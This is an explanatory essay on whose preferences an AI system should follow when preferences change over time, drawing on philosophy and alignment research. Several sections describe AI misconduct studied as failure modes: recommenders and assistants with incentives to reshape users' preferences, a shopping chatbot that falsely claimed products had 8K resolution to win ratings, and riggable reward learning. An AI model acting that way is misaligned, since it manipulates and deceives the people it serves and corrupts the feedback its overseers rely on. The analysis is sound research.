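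The rule never produces a cycle of strict rankings, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. It also never ranks an option below another in the same set if the person would choose that option from the set under some condition that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it ranks more pairs than any other rule with this second property.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can still leave many options unranked. For example, a person with present bias might multiply the value of everything after today by an extra 0.95. If two plans each offer only a single reward, k days from now, Bernheim and Rangel's formula for such people implies that the better reward ranks above the other only if it is worth more than 1/0.95^(k − 1) times as much. That is about 1.6 times as much for k = 10, about 4.4 times for k = 30, and more than 100 million times for a reward a year away. The requirement is so severe because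 the rule covers every possible sequence of decisions, including ones in which the person repeatedly gives up some future benefit for a small one today. Bernheim and Rangel note that their rule may therefore be useful for short-term procrastination but of little use for retirement.

Their rule doesn't depend on the date if the analyst knows everything the person would choose on every date, but a real procedure has only the choices recorded so far. On day 5, the 100 ranks above the 50 in the record, but by day 10 that ranking is gone. Once the record covers every pair of options, further choices can remove strict rankings but never add them. Someone who extracted Nadia's preferences this way for 30 years might end up with fewer strict rankings than they had after the first month.

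One way to recover some rankings is to discard unreliable choices. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore choices in which people misperceived their options, such as those of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Discarding such choices won't resolve a conflict between dates when the person understands the options on both. Some would trust the choice made in advance because temptation hasn't distorted it, and others would trust the one made on the day because the person fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle which one to trust.

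They argue that asking the person which choice should count doesn't help. If yesterday's choice conflicts with today's, the person has to answer yesterday or earlier for the answer to guide both, so the answer is another choice made at a distance. Giving it special authority would assume what the question was meant to decide, and asking who should have that authority leads to another question of the same kind. Armstrong's third step also faces this difficulty, because Nadia's meta-preferences have dates too.

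Bernheim and Rangel also examine what happens if the rule counts only decisions that settle a whole plan at once, and ignores those made in stages. For a person with present bias and an ordinary budget, the best plan is then whichever one they prefer on the first date. By the second date, the person can no longer choose what to consume on the first, so no later choice can contradict the original ranking of complete plans. The first date is just when the analysis begins, so if an economist starts it in March instead of January, the March preferences determine the best plan.

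### The nobleman and the deathbed priest

Richard Brandt thought this whole line of work was confused. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he argued that an instruction to satisfy someone's desires as fully as possible over a lifetime doesn't describe a definite plan, because the desires change. His best-known example is a man who rejects religion for most of his life and wants no priest at his death, then weakens on his deathbed and asks for one. The priest should be called if the man's latest desire decides the matter, but not if the desire he held longest does. Brandt also imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone would book the ride if the man no longer wanted it at 50. Brandt concluded that we should aim at happiness instead of satisfying desires.

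One reply is that a desire should count only towards what happens while the person has it. R. M. Hare took roughly this position in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he separated what people want now for now from what they want now for a later time, and set the second kind aside. The target date then always equals the outcome date. The man at 50 decides about his birthday, the dying man gets his priest, and Nadia gets curry at the table. This rule gives definite answers, so Brandt's charge that there is no coherent plan seems too strong. But it also has unwelcome results, because it ignores Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food and gives no weight to what people want to happen after they die.

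Derek Parfit offered a narrower reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which is that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it when evening comes. If the boy's wish is of this kind, it lapses when he stops wanting the ride, and nobody has to overrule him. An extraction procedure could test for this condition by including the question "Would you still want this to happen if you had stopped wanting it?"

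For some people, one date can be fixed. In the same book, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

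The proposals for choosing and combining dates conflict on what the nobleman's wife should do. Armstrong's procedure gives away the land if the date t falls in the nobleman's youth, and keeps it if t falls in his middle age. Giving older answers less weight favours keeping the land, as does Hare's rule. Pettigrew's approach counts both the younger and the older self, so the result depends on their weights. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither giving the land away nor keeping it above the other, though it might still rank both above letting the fields go to ruin.

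Parfit thought the wife could reasonably believe that the older man had no power to release her from the promise, because she had made it to the younger one. On this view, the young man's wishes keep their force after he has changed. The usual reply is that they are the same man, so he can release his wife from the promise whatever his age when she made it. A critic might add that a person's earlier wishes have no special authority over later ones. If the nobleman had been a fervent defender of serfdom at 20 and a socialist at 50, few readers would want his wife to hold him to the document.

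That reversal suggests people's sympathy for the young nobleman comes partly from their approval of his ideals. If so, the example gives little support to a general rule that earlier preferences take priority. The reason his preferences changed also matters. He might have learned something about land reform that would have persuaded his younger self, or he might just have grown used to being rich. And if his wife had spent twenty years talking him out of his socialism, she could hardly defend keeping the estates by saying she was only doing what he wanted.

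## Whose preferences should a system follow when its own actions change them?

An assistant that acts for someone over many years is in a similar position to the nobleman's wife. What it recommends, repeats or leaves out affects what the person later wants. If its training rewards it for satisfying preferences it has helped to create, changing the person may be the easiest way to earn a high score.

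Carroll and colleagues call this an influence incentive. An objective has one when every policy that is best under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. The definition applies even when the change is a side effect of pursuing another goal.

### A model that includes the person

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function is outside the world being modelled, so the system's actions can't change it.

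The dynamic-reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues puts the person's cognitive state, θ, inside the model. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that an action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives to that step when their cognitive state is θ

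A policy π tells the system what to do in each situation, and the horizon H is the number of steps it plans for. The value of a policy to the person in state θ is

EU_θ(π) = the expected sum of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all H steps.

EU_θ is calculated with the same θ at every step, even when the person is in a different state. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy gives the highest EU_θ for every θ the person could reach. If one policy does, there is no need to choose between the person's earlier and later preferences.

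Treating the person's mind as part of the world, with a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), does not avoid the choice. A step can begin with the person in state θ and end with them in θ′, and they may score it differently in each state. Using θ, the state at the time, already decides whose evaluation counts. A single score per step also has no obvious place for opinions about other times, such as a person's objection today to a future in which a machine manipulates them and they are happy about it.

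Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any rule for scoring a whole course of events, if its states include the full history and it gives reward only at the end. Using an MDP therefore doesn't determine which rule a system should follow.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in an influenced state, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

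| | System leaves him alone | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to leave him alone even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the conspiracy content even when he has stopped believing it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

A designer could score each step by Bob's state at the start (initial reward), his state at that step (real-time reward) or his state at the end (final reward). Over three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state, the totals are:

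| Objective | Never influence | Always influence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Never influence |
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always influence |
| Final reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Always influence |

Under real-time reward, leaving Bob alone for H steps earns 10H. Always influencing him costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, which comes to

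−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Influencing Bob earns more than the 10H from leaving him alone when the number of steps, H, is greater than 200/90, or about 2.2. With two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, while with three steps the totals are 100 and 30. If each step is a week, a system that plans for a year earns 5,000 by influencing Bob and 520 by leaving him alone. Under final reward, influence earns more even with only one step, by 100 to 10, because the last action determines which preferences Bob scores with, and he gives higher scores after being influenced.

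A defender of real-time reward could reply that the example gets Bob's numbers wrong. If natural Bob really hated the prospect, he should have scored the first exposure lower than −100. Over a year of weekly steps, any score below −4,580 would have protected him. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end, because each version of Bob would be choosing numbers to outvote the other.

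They also give an example in which maximizing real-time reward favors influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after the change. In the original state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, the scores are 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

By the test for date-invariance, this person's preferences haven't changed, because each new score is the old one plus 20. Real-time reward adds scores from different states as though they were on a common scale, so it counts the extra 20 as a gain worth pursuing. If the 20 points measure real happiness, pursuing them could be defended as maximising happiness, as Brandt recommended, but that would mean overruling what the person wants in both states.

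### The reluctant poet

Initial reward protects Bob only if the system learns his preferences before anything changes them. If it learns them from influenced Bob, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step and to influence him again if his preferences shift away from it. This is the same reward lock-in as in the earlier therapy example. Relearning his preferences every month might not end the lock-in, since influenced Bob would ask for conspiracy content each time.

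Lock-in can also stop a person from finding something new to like. Carroll and colleagues describe a person and a robot who make soup together in a simulated kitchen. The person cares about the team's score, and at first the only job they enjoy is carrying plates. Doing a job makes them like it more, and delivering one onion moves their preference halfway towards that job. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to block the person from picking up that first onion, even when delivering it would help the team. A robot that maximises real-time reward might block the plates instead, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes delivering onions can do a job they enjoy more often.

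Following a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave the person unchanged, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10. An assistant that maximizes initial reward would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because it scores every step by his original preferences. The objective doesn't reward changing Derek's preferences, but becoming a poet changes them.

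People who write about AI sometimes contrast static alignment, in which a system keeps to the preferences people had when developers trained it, with dynamic alignment, in which it follows their current preferences. Static alignment resembles initial reward, while dynamic alignment could mean real-time reward. In a more cautious version of dynamic alignment, the system would judge the whole future at each step by the person's present preferences, then reassess it by the new ones if they change.

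This version leaves natural Bob alone. It still urges Derek to become a poet, but it lets him stop once he hates it. But it relies on the system ignoring its own later updates. A system that foresaw them would predict that the unhappy Derek would quit poetry, and by present Derek's standards it should prevent that. And if another company's recommender had already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, this system would keep supplying him with conspiracy theories.

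### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the expression in the second column.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
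| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so any influence that ends in approval is acceptable |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) | Ignoring changes should remove the reason to cause them | Locks people in, and can still change them, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ if the system does nothing) × R(θ, t) | People develop without the system, and the target should develop too | Can't aim for anything better than that natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
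| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the development of preferences as it would have been | Without influence, real-time reward seems reasonable | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t), one step at a time | A system that can't see the future can't plan to change it | Less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
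| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for a chosen state θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable θ likes at least as much as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | The system shouldn't harm any of the person's possible selves | Often permits only inaction |

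Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, belongs in the seventh row.

The myopic objective is attractive because Bob's case becomes dangerous only when the system plans three steps ahead. But a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is worthwhile only if the system plans for between 6 and 15 steps, so neither lengthening nor shortening the horizon is always safer.

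Their theorem about long horizons covers problems with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average real-time reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influencing the person is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. This is because any reward lost in changing the person, however large, is lost only once, while the higher reward continues.

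It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It considers only its next choice, but the length of the session also depends on later videos. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on the sessions that the system's choices produce, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

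### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids comparing one self's scores with another's. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it acts only where the person's different preferences agree, but it adds a default of doing nothing where they don't.

Bob shows why the default wins so often. If the system influences him at k of the H steps, natural Bob's total is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k.

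Inaction gives natural Bob 10H, so he accepts only k = 0. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 a step and would gain enormously from the alternative, but natural Bob's veto is enough to rule it out. Inaction always passes the test, because the test compares it with itself.

The rule does allow influence in some cases. For example, Taylor is stuck deciding between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

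Agreement of this kind becomes harder to find as systems gain power. An action must be acceptable under the preferences of every cognitive state the system could bring about, including states that only manipulation would produce, so a system with more ways to change people has more sets of preferences to satisfy. Inaction can also be hard to define. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A feed has to show something, and whatever it shows will affect its readers.

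Their results are counterexamples from small invented cases. They prove that an objective can fail, but they don't show how often a deployed system would fail in the same way. The designers in these cases are also assumed to know every reachable reward function and how each action would change the person. With real people, designers would have to estimate both, and their errors would add to a problem that exists even with full knowledge.

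### Asking after the consequences

Chatbot training resembles final reward in that an annotator reads a whole response before judging it, so the response can affect the standard by which the annotator judges. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and concealment by language models fit this pattern, although RLHF matches their objective only under several idealised assumptions.

Later feedback might help if the person has seen the results of the advice by then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that helps people shop. The chatbot can see a table of three products with their prices and features, but the customer can't see all of it and has to ask. One customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The customer then buys a product or leaves, and rates the service.

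The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase had turned out. A larger language model played the customer during training, made the decisions, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. The shopping task had 10,000 training comparisons.

The result for the customer was scored separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another one, the score is 0.8.

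When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to make customers optimistic. In one conversation, it claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained on later ratings told the customer that none of them had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people recruited online, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

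| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The honesty also seemed to carry over to other tasks. On a benchmark that includes questions designed to expose invented facts, the average score was 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on later feedback.

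Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating contains a forecast of the outcome, which the chatbot can distort. Their method takes the outcome from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more favourable by exaggerating.

This corrects mistaken beliefs. The experiment gave each customer a fixed requirement, so someone who needed 8K resolution before the purchase still needed it afterwards. The later rating was better informed but reflected the same preference. Bob's case is different because the content changes what he wants. If the recommender showed him the consequences and then asked for a rating, influenced Bob would know what had happened to him and still give it 100. Training on later feedback would reward the influence more strongly than training on natural Bob's first reaction.

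A developer who delays feedback therefore needs to know which kind of change to expect in the meantime. Delay helps when people mainly learn facts that the system can't control, but it is risky when the system influences the person who will give the feedback.

### Learners that can't steer the answer

A system that learns preferences while it acts can influence what it learns without changing the person much. Suppose Nadia's assistant has to place a standing order and can ask her only once what she wants. She has an 80% chance of saying curry if it asks when she is hungry, and a 30% chance if it asks when she is full. Otherwise she says soup. The assistant scores 10 for satisfying a wish for curry and 6 for satisfying a wish for soup. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 if it asks when she is hungry and 7.2 if it asks when she is full, so it will wait until she is hungry, even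 though it learns nothing more about her by doing so.

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change its expected result. In an unriggable process, the average probability finally assigned to each possible reward function is the same under every policy. The system can still learn, because individual answers can move the probability up or down, but it can't choose the direction in advance.

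Armstrong and his co-authors show that a riggable learner may choose one policy even when another is better under every candidate reward function. For example, if waiting made both dishes worth 1 less, Nadia's assistant would still wait, because 8.2 is more than 7.2. Optimizing real-time reward led to the same mistake in the example where both versions of the person preferred inaction.

The paper also defines a stricter property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment that settle what the reward function is. In symbols, for a history of observations h and possible environments μ,

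P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The system's actions affect which evidence it sees, and therefore P(μ | h), but not how the right reward function depends on the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse is also true if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

Someone could make Nadia's assistant uninfluenceable by defining its target as what she would have said at noon on 1 June if it had never contacted her. Her answers at other times would then be evidence of what she would have said, and the assistant would gain nothing by questioning her while she was hungry, because it would have to correct for her hunger. But this definition depends on a chosen date and an imagined course of events. Choosing 1 December instead could produce an equally uninfluenceable process with a different result.

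An uninfluenceable process also only prevents an assistant from influencing what it learns. The assistant could learn Derek's ambition without steering him, and then push him into poetry because the reward function rewards that.

Armstrong has also worked on indifference, which cancels what a system would gain from a change of reward function. When the change occurs, the system receives a correction equal to the value it expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one. If the system influences Bob at the first of the 52 weekly steps, the remaining 51 are worth 5,100 under his new scores and 510 under his old ones, so the correction is 510 − 5,100 = −4,590. The total for influencing him becomes −100 + 5,100 − 4,590 = 410, less than the 520 for leaving him alone.

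The correction works here because natural Bob dislikes the first exposure. If he slightly enjoyed his first conspiracy video and scored it at 11 instead of −100, the total for showing it would be 521, and the system would show it despite its later effect on his preferences. The correction makes the system indifferent to changes in Bob's preferences, so it has no incentive to cause them for their own sake or to prevent them.

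### Which changes are legitimate?

Most readers will think the recommender should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her tired. When tired, she scores inaction at 10 and nudges at −100. When energetic, she scores inaction at −100 and nudges at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

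Here, many people would side with the influenced version. But any objective that uses only the scores and probabilities has to treat Diana and Bob alike, so if the right answers differ, it will get at least one of them wrong. The model probably leaves out relevant information, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. But someone then has to decide what else to include, and they can't do that from people's scores alone.

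Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) proposes judging a change in values by how it comes about. People's values are malleable, and there are some changes that a good system shouldn't prevent, such as those that come from education or friendship. Ammann therefore argues that alignment needs a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Her account centres on self-determination. A change has a better claim to legitimacy if the person takes an active part in it and stays able to question it and change course.

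On this view, it matters whether Diana hired the trainer to get her off the sofa, and whether she can switch it off. If Bob had looked for the arguments himself, compared them with what critics say and stayed free to leave, his new beliefs would still be false, but they would be more his own. This view handles the two cases better than any formula based on their scores. It is harder to apply to values people absorbed as children, which they rarely chose but mostly don't regard as illegitimate. A capable system might also steer someone's reflection, while it still feels free, by choosing which arguments they meet and in what order.

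Kanwal and Tran try to write such considerations as constraints. They regard ParetoUD as too conservative, because influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome, and they want designers to govern it. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only by policies that satisfy five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
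- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, judging from their preferences at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences don't move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences aren't expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what they want, the more it keeps their options open.

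The conditions rule out different cases. Reflective endorsement would stop the assistant that traps Derek in poetry, because Derek judges the change afterward, when he is unhappy. It wouldn't stop the recommender from influencing Bob, who ends up content. Epistemic integrity could protect Bob, because conspiracy content gives him false beliefs. Only a limit on influence might stop a system that turned a contented village doctor into a contented city banker without lying.

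That limit is the most precise of the five. At each step t, the system compares the person's expected preferences under its own policy π with those under the baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = the distance between E_π[θ_t] and E_π₀[θ_t].

The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone all the way to the cap in one step.

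The budget counts a lasting change again every week. Suppose an assistant helps someone acquire a lasting love of reading that puts them 0.1 away from the baseline. Each week adds another 0.1 to the sum, so a budget of 10 runs out after 100 weeks, even though the person's preferences haven't changed since the first. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large changes that cancel out. A policy with an even chance of pushing someone to either political extreme might leave their expected position unchanged.

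Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch. They leave the distance measure, the budget, the other thresholds and the baseline open, and they report no experiments with it. They suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing course involves addiction or discrimination.

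For Diana, the choice of baseline could decide the matter. Each successful nudge uses up some of the budget if the baseline is an evening with no trainer. But if the baseline is an evening with a good human trainer, who would have had her off the sofa by six, leaving her alone counts as influence instead.

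## Would reflection give the same answer whatever the starting date?

Bob and Diana each have two conflicting sets of preferences. Instead of choosing one set, an assistant could try to serve what each person would want after thinking it over with all the facts. If natural Bob and influenced Bob would end up agreeing after this reflection, it wouldn't matter which of them the assistant questioned. This is the appeal of reflective endorsement, the approval a preference keeps, or would keep, after the person examines it. Philosophers have defined it in several ways, but each definition starts with a person as they are on some date.

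### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. Frankfurt thinks this addict acts against his own will when he takes the drug, because he has sided with the desire to abstain. An extraction procedure based on this idea would count a desire only if the person wants to act on it. For someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, it would return a preference for quitting.

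Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have special authority. Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), using the example of a woman who sadistically wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with her wish, but perhaps only because they disapprove of sadism. They might not side with the wish of someone who wanted to be less kind.

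The person could also have desires about their second-order desires, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought people could stop the series by committing themselves wholeheartedly to one desire, but they may commit to different desires at different times. Parfit's young nobleman is wholeheartedly a socialist, and in middle age he may be just as wholehearted about keeping his land. He would then pass Frankfurt's test at both ages, so the test doesn't help his wife decide what to do.

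### What a better informed person would want

Brandt thought that satisfying a lifetime's changing desires was not a coherent aim, but he did propose a test for individual desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he counts a desire as rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. Suppose someone refuses to eat fish because a bad one made them ill as a child. If dwelling on how rarely this happens would remove the aversion, Brandt would call the aversion irrational.

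Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a person advised by a version of themselves who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Railton concludes that clear fluids are better for him. The adviser must choose for the actual Lonnie rather than for himself, because a fully informed person has no use for a map but would want their lost and uninformed self to have one.

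In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. He counts something as a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means imagining it as fully as possible. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child would have to imagine parenthood that fully and notice whether they wanted to want it.

All three definitions still depend on the date. Brandt limits the relevant information to what the science and public evidence of the person's own day support, so a smoker in 1930 and a smoker in 1980 with identical psychologies could have had different rational desires. Railton's adviser considers the person's present situation and starts with their present temperament. Lewis refers to the dispositions people actually have and accepts that people with different dispositions might have different values.

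### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The system would then act on the wishes that agree with one another.

In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky counts box B as what Fred really wants. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. If the system predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes.

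Yudkowsky describes the difficulties of extrapolation with three measures:

- Spread is high when the extrapolation has several likely results. For example, Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is high when Fred contradicts himself. He might not want a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is high when the result would be hard to explain to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance result as soon as he heard it, but he wouldn't understand a long-distance one at all.

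When people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the system considers how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the result depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the system should keep their options open and wait. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

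Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That wouldn't justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it would be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. Before finishing the paper, he decided that such rules might suit a later stage better than the system's starting design.

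The extrapolation begins with a readout of people's brains or a model of their minds, and its first round covers the billions of people alive at the time. The result may depend heavily on the starting state. Yudkowsky thinks that extrapolating a six-month-old baby from its psychology alone could produce something very unlike a human adult, because the plan for growing into an adult lies in the baby's genes and its parents' minds. He suggests that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any other mind to grow into that range first. That would exclude some starting dates, but people would have to choose which ones.

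### The same end point from every date

For the starting date not to matter, reflection has to carry the preferences of every candidate date to the same end point. Let s(t) be the person's preferences at date t, and let F be one step of reflection, such as hearing an argument and reconsidering. Repeating the step gives F(s), F(F(s)) and so on. If this sequence settles down, let L(s) be the point where it settles. The condition is

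L(s(t)) = L(s(t′)) for all candidate dates t and t′,

where the equals sign means that both sides express the same preferences.

An end point L is stable if F(L) = L, meaning that further reflection wouldn't change the person's preferences. But a person can have more than one stable end point, and their starting date may determine which one they reach.

Suppose the nobleman thinks he should give away a share x of his land, where x is between 0 and 1. He says 0.48 in March and 0.52 in April. If he is more easily convinced by arguments for the side he already favours, one step of reflection might change x to 3x² − 2x³, which moves him further in the direction he was leaning. Another way of reflecting might change x to 0.5x + 0.3, which moves him halfway towards 0.6.

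| Steps of reflection | 3x² − 2x³, from March | 3x² − 2x³, from April | 0.5x + 0.3, from March | 0.5x + 0.3, from April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Under 3x² − 2x³, he ends up keeping everything if he starts in March and giving everything away if he starts in April. Both 0 and 1 are stable, so more reflection of the same kind would not change his conclusion. Under 0.5x + 0.3, he ends at 0.6 wherever he starts.

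The condition covers only the dates on which the person might start, so 3x² − 2x³ can also satisfy it. If the nobleman's answers had varied between 0.6 and 0.9, he would have ended at 1 every time. The end point depends on the starting date when his answers on the possible dates fall on both sides of 0.5. Near 0.5, each step makes a small gap between answers about one and a half times as large, whereas 0.5x + 0.3 halves every gap. Any way of reflecting that shrinks all gaps by at least some fixed proportion leads to a single end point, but nobody has shown that human reflection does this.

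Date-invariance alone doesn't make a definition good, since a rule that ignores the person is also date-invariant. If everybody reflected by 0.5x + 0.3, the definition would have much the same defect, because everyone would end at 0.6 wherever they started. The result would be more personal if the constants differed between people. For example, the nobleman's sister might reflect by 0.5x + 0.1 and end at 0.2 from every start. A good definition needs an end point that depends on lasting facts about the person but not on facts that vary between the candidate dates.

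### Reasons to expect agreement

Some preferences differ between dates because the person is mistaken on at least one date, and better information would remove those differences. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about its happiness, no matter how fond of it he had been that week. Influenced Bob may be in a similar position. If he wants conspiracy content because he believes it, learning the facts should bring his preferences closer to natural Bob's. If he wants it because it excites him, he could accept all the facts and still want it.

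People also keep many of the same characteristics from one date to the next. Railton thinks that what an informed Lonnie would want depends on underlying facts about Lonnie, including the state of his body, and these are the same whether he craves milk or coffee. This is a good reason to expect convergence between Nadia hungry and Nadia full, since she has the same memories and much the same character in both states. The reason is weaker for someone at 16 and the same person at 60, because more of the underlying facts will have changed.

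Moral realists have another reason to expect agreement, because they believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If reflection tracked those truths, it would reach the same moral answers from any starting date, just as two watches set by the same accurate clock will agree however wrong they were before. This applies only to moral questions, so it wouldn't help Nadia choose between curry and soup. On the view that Carlsmith examines, a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable instead of detecting value that was already there, so there are no independent facts about value to make the answers agree.

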